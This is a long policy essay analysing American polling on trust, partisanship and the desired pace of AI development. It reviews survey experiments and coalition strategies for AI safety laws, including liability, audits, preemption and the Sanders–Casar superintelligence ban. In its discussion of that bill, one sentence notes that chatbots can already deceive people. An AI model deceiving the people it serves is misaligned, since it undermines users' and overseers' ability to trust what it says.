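The question about pace has to be the main one, because a person can support AI's development and still want it to slow down. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) used a seven-point question on whether people oppose or support "the further development of artificial intelligence", which would be a useful addition but a poor replacement. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a similar question that ran for 82 weeks between 2020 and 2022, and the average answer never fell below the midpoint.

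The table shows what different explanations predict about need for chaos among people who give each answer.

| Explanation | "Too fast" | "About right" | "Too slowly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos-seekers hope AI will destroy the social order | Low | Low | High |
| Chaos-seekers see AI as part of the social order | High | Low | Low |
| Chaos-seekers are split between these views | High | Low | High |

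If chaos-seekers are split, a correlation could be close to zero and hide the pattern, so researchers should compare the three groups directly. They should also control for age, gender and willingness to take risks. Men score higher on need for chaos and are less likely to think AI is moving too fast, which could create a link between the two even if need for chaos has no effect on views about AI.

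Careless answers are a bigger threat. Suppose that 200 people in a sample of 10,000 sincerely think AI is moving too slowly, and that another 400 click at random. About 100 of the random clickers will choose "too slowly", a third of everyone who does. Random clickers will also average 4 on the 7-point need for chaos scale, when the true average is about 2. The "too slowly" group would then score about 0.6 of a point higher than everyone else, nearly half a standard deviation, even if nobody in it really wanted chaos.

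*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a case in which inattentive and fraudulent respondents produced a false result, and attention checks did not fully solve the problem. The result disappeared when the researchers used a larger and better panel. Asking about the pace of AI again in the second interview would also help, because only about a quarter of respondents who click at random would give the same answer twice.

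The survey should also include a question on whether respondents expect AI to weaken or strengthen governments and large companies. If the hypothesis is right, need for chaos should correlate with wanting faster AI development mainly among people who expect AI to weaken these institutions. Researchers could test this more directly by having half of the respondents read that AI will break up powerful institutions and the other half read that it will entrench them. Chaos-seekers who read the first text should want faster development more than those who read the second.

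## Party, ideology and who holds power

Few people want to destroy institutions, but many Americans distrust the government only while the other party runs it. Researchers can therefore easily mistake the effect of party loyalty for an effect of trust, especially if people also take their opinions on AI from their party's leaders.

### Trust that follows the presidency

Pew Research Center measured confidence in the regulation and development of AI in 2024, under President Biden, and again in February 2026, under President Trump. The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters with little or no confidence.

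| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government. The figure for all Americans rose only from 62% to 67% because the changes in the two parties partly offset each other.

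Confidence in companies changed less, but the parties went from agreeing in 2024 to being 12 percentage points apart by 2026. In the 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues, distrust of AI companies was the clearer predictor of wanting a slowdown. It also had the advantage of depending little on who was president, though that advantage is now smaller.

The change is also visible for individual companies. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) put OpenAI's reputation score 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. For Anthropic the gap was 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026). Earlier in the year, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.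 His hostility may have kept Republicans from warming to Anthropic as they did to its competitors. But the company was new to the poll in 2026, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes a March 2025 survey in which 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union to. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU. Democrats' low trust in the United States therefore does not mean that most of them distrust institutions in general.

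### Jones's daily survey

Pollsters usually repeat a question only once or twice a year, so they can't tell exactly when opinions changed. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 Americans every day since 18 April 2024, at his own expense. The 2026 edition of his *Support for AI Development* covers 8,551 respondents up to 31 May 2026. A computer program recruits them at random from about 90,000 eligible members of Prolific, asks them six questions and publishes the results.

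Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones scores the seven possible answers from −3 to +3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30.

Jones estimates that support rose by about 0.4 of a point a year until 18 April 2025, give or take five weeks, and then fell by almost a full point a year. He predicted that the average would be close to zero by December 2026.

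The published margins of error, about 0.05 of a point for each 30-day average, look too small. Each average comes from about 330 people, and Jones's other results imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of around 1.6, which would give a margin of about 0.18. Even with the larger margin, a fall of 0.53 is too large to be due to chance.

Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did when the survey began, but from December 2024 Republicans supported it more. Trump had won the election the month before and had not yet taken office, so if party explains the change, people were responding to the coming change of power rather than to anything the new government had done. Jones suggests that Elon Musk's association with AI may also have worried Democrats. The exact month of the switch is uncertain because the gap between the parties in any single month has a margin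 of error of about 0.4 points, but Republicans stayed ahead for the next year and a half.

Party can't explain the overall fall in support. If Democrats had become less supportive of AI only because they lost power, Republican support should have risen by about as much, and the average would have stayed the same. Support also fell faster among younger people. Jones invited respondents to explain their answers and found that a growing share mentioned water or electricity, which suggests that data centres were part of the reason.

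Jones concludes that the rapid development of AI has not yet made Americans want to pause it, but his question can't establish this. In February 2026 most Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, while the average answer to Jones's question was still positive, so many people apparently support further development but want it to be slower. His respondents may also be unusually relaxed about AI, as Prolific members were when Pauketat and colleagues compared them with a commercial panel.

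### Trust and willingness to take risks

Jones also measured generalised trust, by asking whether most people can be trusted, and willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support averaged 1.11 among people who said most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who said you can't be too careful. Each additional point on the risk scale was associated with 0.20 more support.

The whole difference between trusting and careful people is about as large as one step on an 11-step risk scale. People at opposite ends of that scale differ by about 2 points. The correlations below are estimated from the published confidence intervals. They allow a fairer comparison because they account for how people are spread across each measure.

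| Comparison | Difference in support | Approximate correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting and careful people | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| One more point of risk willingness | 0.20 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Men and women | 0.67 | 0.20 | 4% |

Willingness to take risks explains about 20 times as much of the variance as generalised trust. Some of that may reflect gender, which Jones did not adjust for, since men tend to be more willing to take risks. He thinks the two-answer trust question may hide a stronger link and recommends an 11-point version. He did not measure trust in institutions, so his data can't show whether it matters more than trust in other people.

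By contrast, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found in a 2021 survey that people who generally avoid risks were more supportive of using AI. Their model also included scepticism about technology, measured partly by agreement that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable". Holding that scepticism fixed may remove the main reason cautious people dislike AI. If so, Jones's risk question may partly measure fear of technology.

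### Incumbents and party cues

Party could affect opinions about AI's pace in two ways. People may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party controls the government that will use and regulate it. Or they may take cues from their party's leaders and adopt their positions. Either would explain why Republicans overtook Democrats, because Trump both won power and promoted AI.

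In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 Americans. Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans were, even after controlling for income, religion and programming experience. If people mainly wanted their own party in charge of AI, Republicans should have been more supportive. The result is easier to reconcile with the idea that people take cues from party leaders, since AI was not yet a major subject for those leaders, but that idea doesn't explain why Democrats were more supportive.

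Democrats' growing worry about AI doesn't match changes of government well either. According to Anderson and Bishop, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, all under a Democratic president, and then only to 51% by June 2025. As both explanations predict, Republicans' concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, about level with Democrats'.

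An experiment could test for cue-taking directly. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two on trade, randomly varying which parties supported a hypothetical free trade agreement. Respondents were less supportive when they read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. The same design could easily be used for a pause on AI, but no published experiment seems to have done so.

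Republican leaders have not persuaded most of their voters that AI should go faster. In a poll by YouGov (2026) for The Economist, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was wider in AP-NORC's September poll, but most Republicans still gave that answer (54%, compared with 76% of Democrats). In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opposed regulation. The following month, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities of both parties supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, although respondents found the argument that rules could harm innovation fairly convincing.

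Republicans also support rules that could delay new models. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* So far, party seems to have affected whom Americans trust with AI more than how fast they want it to develop.

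### Republican voters and preemption

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to pass preemption, a national law that would block states from making their own AI rules. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether voters would punish candidates for supporting it. They work for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption. They say they tried to word their questions neutrally, but their report describes Republican leaders as trying to "jam preemption" into bills, so its conclusions warrant some caution.

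The institute surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, combining a national sample with larger samples from Michigan and five Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. Each respondent considered a congressional candidate in their district with a randomly assigned party and policy. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

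Trump voters in Republican states, a group that here includes conservatives who hadn't voted, preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable and strongly opposed Republican candidates who supported preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* presents this as a rejection of accelerationism, but a company can be liable for harming children without developing AI any more slowly, and faster permits, which have the most direct effect on pace, made little difference to these voters.

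Preemption also raises the question of which government should have power. In the states Trump won most easily, it would mostly take power from Republican state governments. In Democratic states it would take power from Democrats, and Republican voters there preferred candidates who supported it. We would expect this if people want whichever government their own party controls to write the rules. Democrats in Republican states fit this explanation less well, because they also opposed Republican candidates who backed preemption, even though it would restrain a state government run by the other party. They may have opposed it because they associated it with Trump.

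The preference of Republicans in Democratic states also contradicts Toscano and Stone's claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners".

The institute also tested five public statements about AI without telling respondents who had made them. The results are for all voters, so they don't show what Trump voters in particular thought.

| Author of the statement | Main point | Agreed |
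|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican | AI is "against the working man" and puts a rich elite in power | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI could greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must help its AI companies win and remove red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

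Hawley's statement is close to a definition of political grievance, and it was more popular than any of the three statements in favour of AI. The pope's statement did best, but an accelerationist could agree with it, since it says only that developers should behave morally. Andreessen's was by far the most extreme. Only 21% disagreed with Sacks's statement, so most voters with an opinion on removing red tape favoured it. This fits poorly with Toscano and Stone's conclusion that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism.

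Respondents had to judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them, so they lacked cues that voters get in real campaigns. A Republican who agreed with Hawley's words might reject them if they came from a Democrat, and this survey can't show how often that would happen.

### Left, right and other values

Ideology could also explain part of the link between distrust and opinions about AI. People on the left tend to be more suspicious of big business, while people on the right tend to be more suspicious of regulation.

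*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the 42nd British Social Attitudes report, examined opinions on eight uses of AI. It scored each person's view of a use from −3 to +3 by subtracting their concern about it from the benefit they perceived. It compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third, with about 1,080 people in each group. "Libertarian" here means socially liberal and has little to do with free markets.

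| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Ideology made the most difference to people's views on AI that the police or the welfare system would use on people, and hardly any to their views on chatbots. It also made little difference to support for rules: 76% of the left-wing group said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, compared with 70% of the right-wing group. Sippy and colleagues found that income and digital skills predicted this answer better than political views did. Their question was about comfort, so the answers don't show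 whether either group wants slower development.

In the United States, conservatives who dislike AI don't necessarily want the government to restrain it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 adults and found that conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI but also less supportive of government regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern among local officials in 2022 and 2023. Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views on what AI would do but differed more on what the government should do about it. Even so, most Republican officials supported regulation by 2023.

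O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured two values that explain more than the labels "liberal" and "conservative" do. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they are of many technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, which was unexpected because they tend to be wary of new technology. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. A similar hope might lead someone to prefer an algorithm to a biased official.

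The researchers' model explained 20% of the variance in support for government regulation when it included these two values along with risk aversion and scepticism about technology, and 8% without them. The technology workers were much keener than the public on using AI but equally supportive of government regulation, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to require opposing regulation.

Trust in science also overlaps with party, since Democrats trust scientists more than Republicans do. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, lists trust in science among the main predictors of how concerned Americans are about AI, along with gender, experience with chatbots, and whether people prefer precaution or unrestricted innovation. The link between trust in science and concern about AI could therefore partly reflect differences between the parties.

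News stories have begun to describe a growing partisan divide over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) covers a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. The researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and sorted them into four groups by who they expected to gain or lose from AI. People who expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers favoured policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education.

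Membership of these groups was related to party, but Dolan's headline makes the divide sound more settled than it is, since the researchers describe early divisions that politicians could exploit. Their study was also about jobs and prices, and someone who wants to protect jobs from automation may not mind rapid AI progress in chemistry. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by the same researchers (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues), found Democrats more favourable to AI relative to moving jobs abroad. That finding compares two threats to employment and doesn't imply that Democrats want faster AI development.

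### How much of the link remains

Party affects both trust and opinions on AI's pace, but too weakly to explain the strongest link between the two. If party were the only reason distrust and wanting slower AI went together, the correlation between them would equal party's correlation with distrust multiplied by party's correlation with views on pace.

In Pew's 2026 figures, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies. If the parties are the same size, this implies a correlation of about 0.12 between party and distrust of companies. AP-NORC's figures imply a correlation of about 0.23 between party and saying that AI is developing too fast.

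0.12 × 0.23 ≈ 0.03

With YouGov's smaller party gap, the result is below 0.01. In the 2023 American survey, the correlation between distrust of AI companies and support for a slowdown was 0.41, so party could account for less than a tenth of it. The same calculation for distrust of the government also gives about 0.03, compared with 0.28 in the survey. These estimates are rough because they combine yes-or-no answers from several polls and use party gaps from 2026, when the parties differed more over AI companies than in 2024.

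The 2023 data suggest the same. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for demographics, exposure to AI and how liberal or conservative people were, the coefficient for trust in companies fell only slightly. However, they didn't control for party itself, and their survey came before the parties diverged over AI companies.

A spurious correlation of 0.03 matters more when the effect is small. The coefficient for trust in government in that survey was only +0.09, and the correlation with generalised trust in Jones's data is about 0.06. Both results are tentative until someone repeats the analysis with party held fixed.

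Controlling for ideology can also remove part of the grievance being studied. On the British Social Attitudes scale, people score as more left-wing if they agree that there is one law for the rich and one for the poor, or that big business benefits owners at the expense of workers. Those beliefs are a large part of political grievance. A regression that controls for this scale would compare people who are equally convinced that the system favours the rich, so grievance would appear to make little difference. Similarly, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' measure of scepticism about technology includes the belief that new technologies are mostly about profit, which is close to distrust of companies.

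Party differences can also reflect differences in education. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans frequently used AI at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for education. Democrats are more likely to use AI at work even though they are less likely to trust the companies that make it, which is another reason not to treat use as support.

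### What a change of government should do

If a Democrat becomes president in January 2029, trust in the government to regulate AI will almost certainly rise among Democrats and fall among Republicans. The table shows how opinions on AI's pace should then change under each of three explanations.

| Explanation | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| People accept faster AI when their own party governs | Less support for restraint | More support for restraint |
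| People take cues from party leaders | Move towards the new president's position | Move towards their own leaders' position, probably away from the president's |
| Party affects trust but not opinions on pace | Little change | Little change |

The most informative case would be a Democratic president who wanted to slow AI. If having their party in power makes people comfortable with AI, Democratic voters should worry less about its pace. If voters follow their leaders, they should become more eager to slow it down. A Democratic president who promoted AI would be much less informative, because both explanations would predict that Democrats would become more enthusiastic.

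If a link between trust in government and views on the pace of AI development came only from party affiliation, it would reverse under a Democratic president, as long as Democrats were still more worried about AI than Republicans. Newspapers could then report that people who trust the government had turned against AI, even though nobody had changed their mind about it. Distrust of AI companies should still predict support for a slowdown within each party, unless that link also came from party affiliation.

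Interviewing the same people before and after the election would be the best way to test these predictions. Jones's survey can show when each party's average changes, but it can't track individuals because he recruits new people every day. He has also committed to running the survey only until June 2027, well before the next presidential election.

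## Building coalitions for AI safety policy

Most Americans in both parties already think AI is moving too fast, so advocates of safety rules don't have to persuade them of that. It is harder to get them to support the same law and keep supporting it once opponents describe its drawbacks. Every such law gives someone power, and many people who want AI slowed distrust the institutions that would have to slow it.

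Advocates can attack the power of AI companies, write rules that people can accept even if they distrust the government, or leave most of the work to experts and officials.

### Campaigning against the companies' power

In the 2023 American survey, people who distrusted AI companies were clearly more likely to want a slowdown, and politicians of either party can appeal to that distrust. Ipsos' *What Americans agree on about AI* predicts "AI populism" if a handful of large companies cause big job losses, since that would feed people's existing dislike of elites.

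The main risk is that the campaign wins something other than safety. According to GZERO Media, Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia by linking high utility bills to data centres and saying they should "pay their fair share". Charging data centres more for electricity may be good policy, but it wouldn't make the models they run any less dangerous. The argument may also suit some safety proposals better than others, because in the 2023 survey distrust of companies hardly predicted support for bans once trust in AI was held fixed.

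### An experiment with real petitions

Campaigners also need to know whether such messages lead people to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), surveying 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024.

Respondents were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with benefits "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two and also mentioned tech tycoons.

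Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose policies from a list. Finally, they could choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or decline to sign any. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. "n.s." means the change could easily be due to chance.

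| | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (n.s.) |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 (n.s.) | −3.4 | −0.9 (n.s.) |
| Willing to sign the balanced petition | +0.6 (n.s.) | +1.3 (n.s.) | +0.8 (n.s.) |
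| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (n.s.) | +0.9 (n.s.) |

The statements moved opinions in the expected directions, but none clearly made people more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. This holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic statement, which is closest to a safety campaign, had no clear effect on signing. Its margin of error is consistent with an increase of about 3 points.

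The pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among respondents over 65, too large an effect to be a chance result of examining many subgroups. Willingness also rose by 5.2 points among people not in work or education, but roughly half or more of that group must have been retired, so this is largely the same result.

Battiston and colleagues also argue that the messages reduced polarisation. They measure polarisation as four times the share of people with the optimistic position multiplied by the share with the pessimistic one, so it equals 1 if people split evenly between the extremes. It was about 0.33 for respondents' beliefs about jobs and about 0.17 for the petitions they signed, where 12% of signatures went to the optimistic petition and 36% to the pessimistic one. But only 320 people, about 3% of the sample, signed a petition, and they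 may be more moderate than people who didn't. The "extreme" petitions were also fairly mild. The pessimistic one asked only for policies to protect workers and a "fair and just transition".

### What this means for campaigns built on grievance

A grievance campaign can probably increase the number of people who tell pollsters that the government should act. The experiment gives little reason to expect many more activists as well, except perhaps among older people.

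Real campaigns also have opponents, and the balanced statement came closest to showing people both sides. Those who read it were more in favour of intervention but less willing to sign. If AI becomes a subject of ordinary political argument, support for rules could grow while fewer people are prepared to act on it. The drop in willingness to sign came mainly from people who had no clear opinion to begin with, the group a new movement would want to recruit.

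The experiment can't show whether blaming the rich helps, because the line about tech tycoons appeared alongside warnings about jobs. One comparison suggests the line added little. Among respondents who passed an attention check, the pessimistic statement raised support for breaking up or regulating big technology companies by 2.5 points, and the optimistic statement, which didn't mention tycoons, raised it by 2.4. Perhaps any statement about AI reminds people that they would like these companies constrained.

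When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Campaigners would have to keep repeating the message, which takes money.

Other message experiments have mostly been about jobs too. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. In another, by Borwein and others, offshoring did more than automation and AI to win votes for candidates who promised to protect workers. Politicians can blame a foreign country when a factory moves to Mexico, but the owners of an AI company may live in the same state as the voters.

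None of these experiments tested a warning about human extinction or compared the same safety message with and without an attack on elites. They are weak evidence about a campaign against dangerous AI, but they do give good reason to doubt that anger automatically leads to action.

### Rules that distrustful people can accept

Advocates can write rules that require less trust in the federal government instead of trying to change whom people trust. The table lists four kinds of such rules.

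| Rule | Whom people have to trust | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Courts and juries | Companies pay only after the harm, if they can pay at all |
| Independent audits | Auditors | Auditors may favour the companies that pay them |
| State-level enforcement | Their own state's government | One state has little control over what companies do elsewhere |
| Published safety evidence | Someone who can interpret it | Publishing a danger doesn't prevent a release |

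Liability has the best evidence of cross-party appeal, since Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. It also needs no new agency, which should please people who think the government interferes too much. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage even if nobody can prove it was careless, so a jury doesn't have to understand how the model works.

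Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer owns $100 billion. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, which gives it a reason to spend far too little on safety. After human extinction, nobody would be alive to sue. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, though no insurer could cover a $5 trillion catastrophe.

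Audits can find a problem before anyone gets hurt. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. But auditors need to be independent of the companies they audit in practice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A state could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers, but then people would have to trust the state to choose well.

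State enforcement is a weaker solution than it looks, because people seem to support state power mainly when their own party holds it. Its main advantage is that some protection survives a change of president, because no single government can abandon every rule.

When companies publish safety evidence, such as the plans that California's SB 53 requires, people who distrust officials can rely on someone else to assess it. For example, a union, church or newspaper can hire an engineer to read the documents. Publication would complement an audit well, but a company could still publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

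Advocates could combine all four rules to cover some of each one's weaknesses. The main problem is that hardly anyone has tested this strategy. Nobody seems to have asked distrustful people whether they would prefer these rules to a federal licence. People who think industry has captured the government may think the same of courts and auditors.

### Relying on experts and officials

The case for a quieter approach is that safety rules are technical and most voters are thinking about something else. Specialists, unlike a crowd, can judge whether a test of a model's ability to help terrorists make a virus is good enough. More Britons and Americans also trust specialists to tell the truth about AI than trust chief executives or government leaders. Officials can also impose requirements that people can't get through a lawsuit, such as testing a model before its release.

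But this strategy depends heavily on who holds office. In two years, the parties switched places on which had more confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and President Trump has opposed strict oversight. A federal approval system is also especially open to accusations of regulatory capture.

Quiet negotiations tend to favour whoever can pay for lobbyists, and an unpopular compromise reached that way may attract little attention. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful models. But headlines in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, first described Governor Kathy Hochul as trying to turn it into a copy of California's SB 53, and later as having gutted it. In *AI populism's safety problem*, also in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim calls betting on strong technocratic rules "optimistic, if not naive".

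### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

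The signatories were an unusually broad group. They included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Gizmodo also listed right-wing broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, the pope's adviser on AI.

The statement's signers agreed on a conclusion without having to agree on the reasons. Its list of concerns runs from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, so someone worried about only one of them could sign. It also didn't specify an enforcer, which allowed supporters of both a strong and a weak federal government to sign.

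People could sign the statement without agreeing on whether it was a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but The Daily Beast quoted him as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Such vagueness helps to collect signatures, but a bill has to specify who decides when the measures are adequate.

The Future of Life Institute tried to build a more lasting coalition in 2026. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes its 33 principles, which include keeping humans in charge of AI, and its "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight at the assembly, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

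### The fights over preemption

The coalition against preemption has had more practical success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year. But in December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* notes that the order went against the wishes of voters in both Republican and Democratic states, "from California to South Dakota".

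Opponents of preemption agreed that states should be allowed to act but didn't have to agree on what states should do, so a Republican who wanted to protect children from chatbots could side with a Democrat who wanted rules against discrimination. Such a coalition is much easier to hold together when it only has to block a proposal.

Federal preemption, which would replace state AI laws with a national one, divides the coalition for AI safety policy. By spring 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was open to negotiating over the White House's plan, which put her at odds with her party, according to Transformer. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, argued that states had to keep their power to pass AI laws. Some Democrats may accept preemption in return for a strong national standard, while some Republicans wouldn't accept it on any terms.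 Safety advocates could benefit from preemption if the national standard is strong enough, but a weak one would leave them with less than they have now.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much more specific than the Statement on Superintelligence. According to its sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), it would:

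- ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, or a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

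Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify themselves or help design biological weapons. Chatbots can already deceive people, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how officials interpreted the deception criterion.

The argument for the bill is partly about the companies' power. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) opens with the line that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". The bill would instead have a federal department write the rules, under a head chosen by the president. Until January 2029 the president would be Trump, who told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Democrats most likely to support the bill also have the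 least confidence in his government to regulate AI.

A new cabinet department doesn't suit the populist right much better. Bannon made the "deconstruction of the administrative state" a goal of Trump's first presidency, so he is unlikely to champion one, even though he was willing to speak at the same conference as Sanders.

Safety advocates are divided too. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and one called "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current course. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying "a more measured approach" was necessary. He had previously called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Casar said others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such a deal.

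A simpler ban would need less trust in the department. For example, Congress could set a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model, which officials could measure without judging whether the model was superintelligent. But developers would probably find ways to train more capable models with the same computing power, and somebody would then have to revise the limit.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

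In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the campaign groups backing AI safety "won big" while the industry's groups had little success. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money from cryptocurrency and AI groups in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

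The results are weaker evidence for safety campaigns when the candidates are sorted by party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists how the main groups' candidates did. The table counts only the candidates Gage names, so it leaves out the industry network's wins in safe seats, which she mentions without naming the winners.

| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (funded by investors and OpenAI's president) | 1 won | 3 lost |
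| Alliance for a Better Future (pro-AI, backs Republicans) | None | 3 lost |
| Public First (pro-safety, funded largely by Anthropic) | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, regardless of who funded them, so party alone would have predicted all but one of these results. In Florida's 25th district, where the two large networks backed opposing candidates, the industry network's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican.

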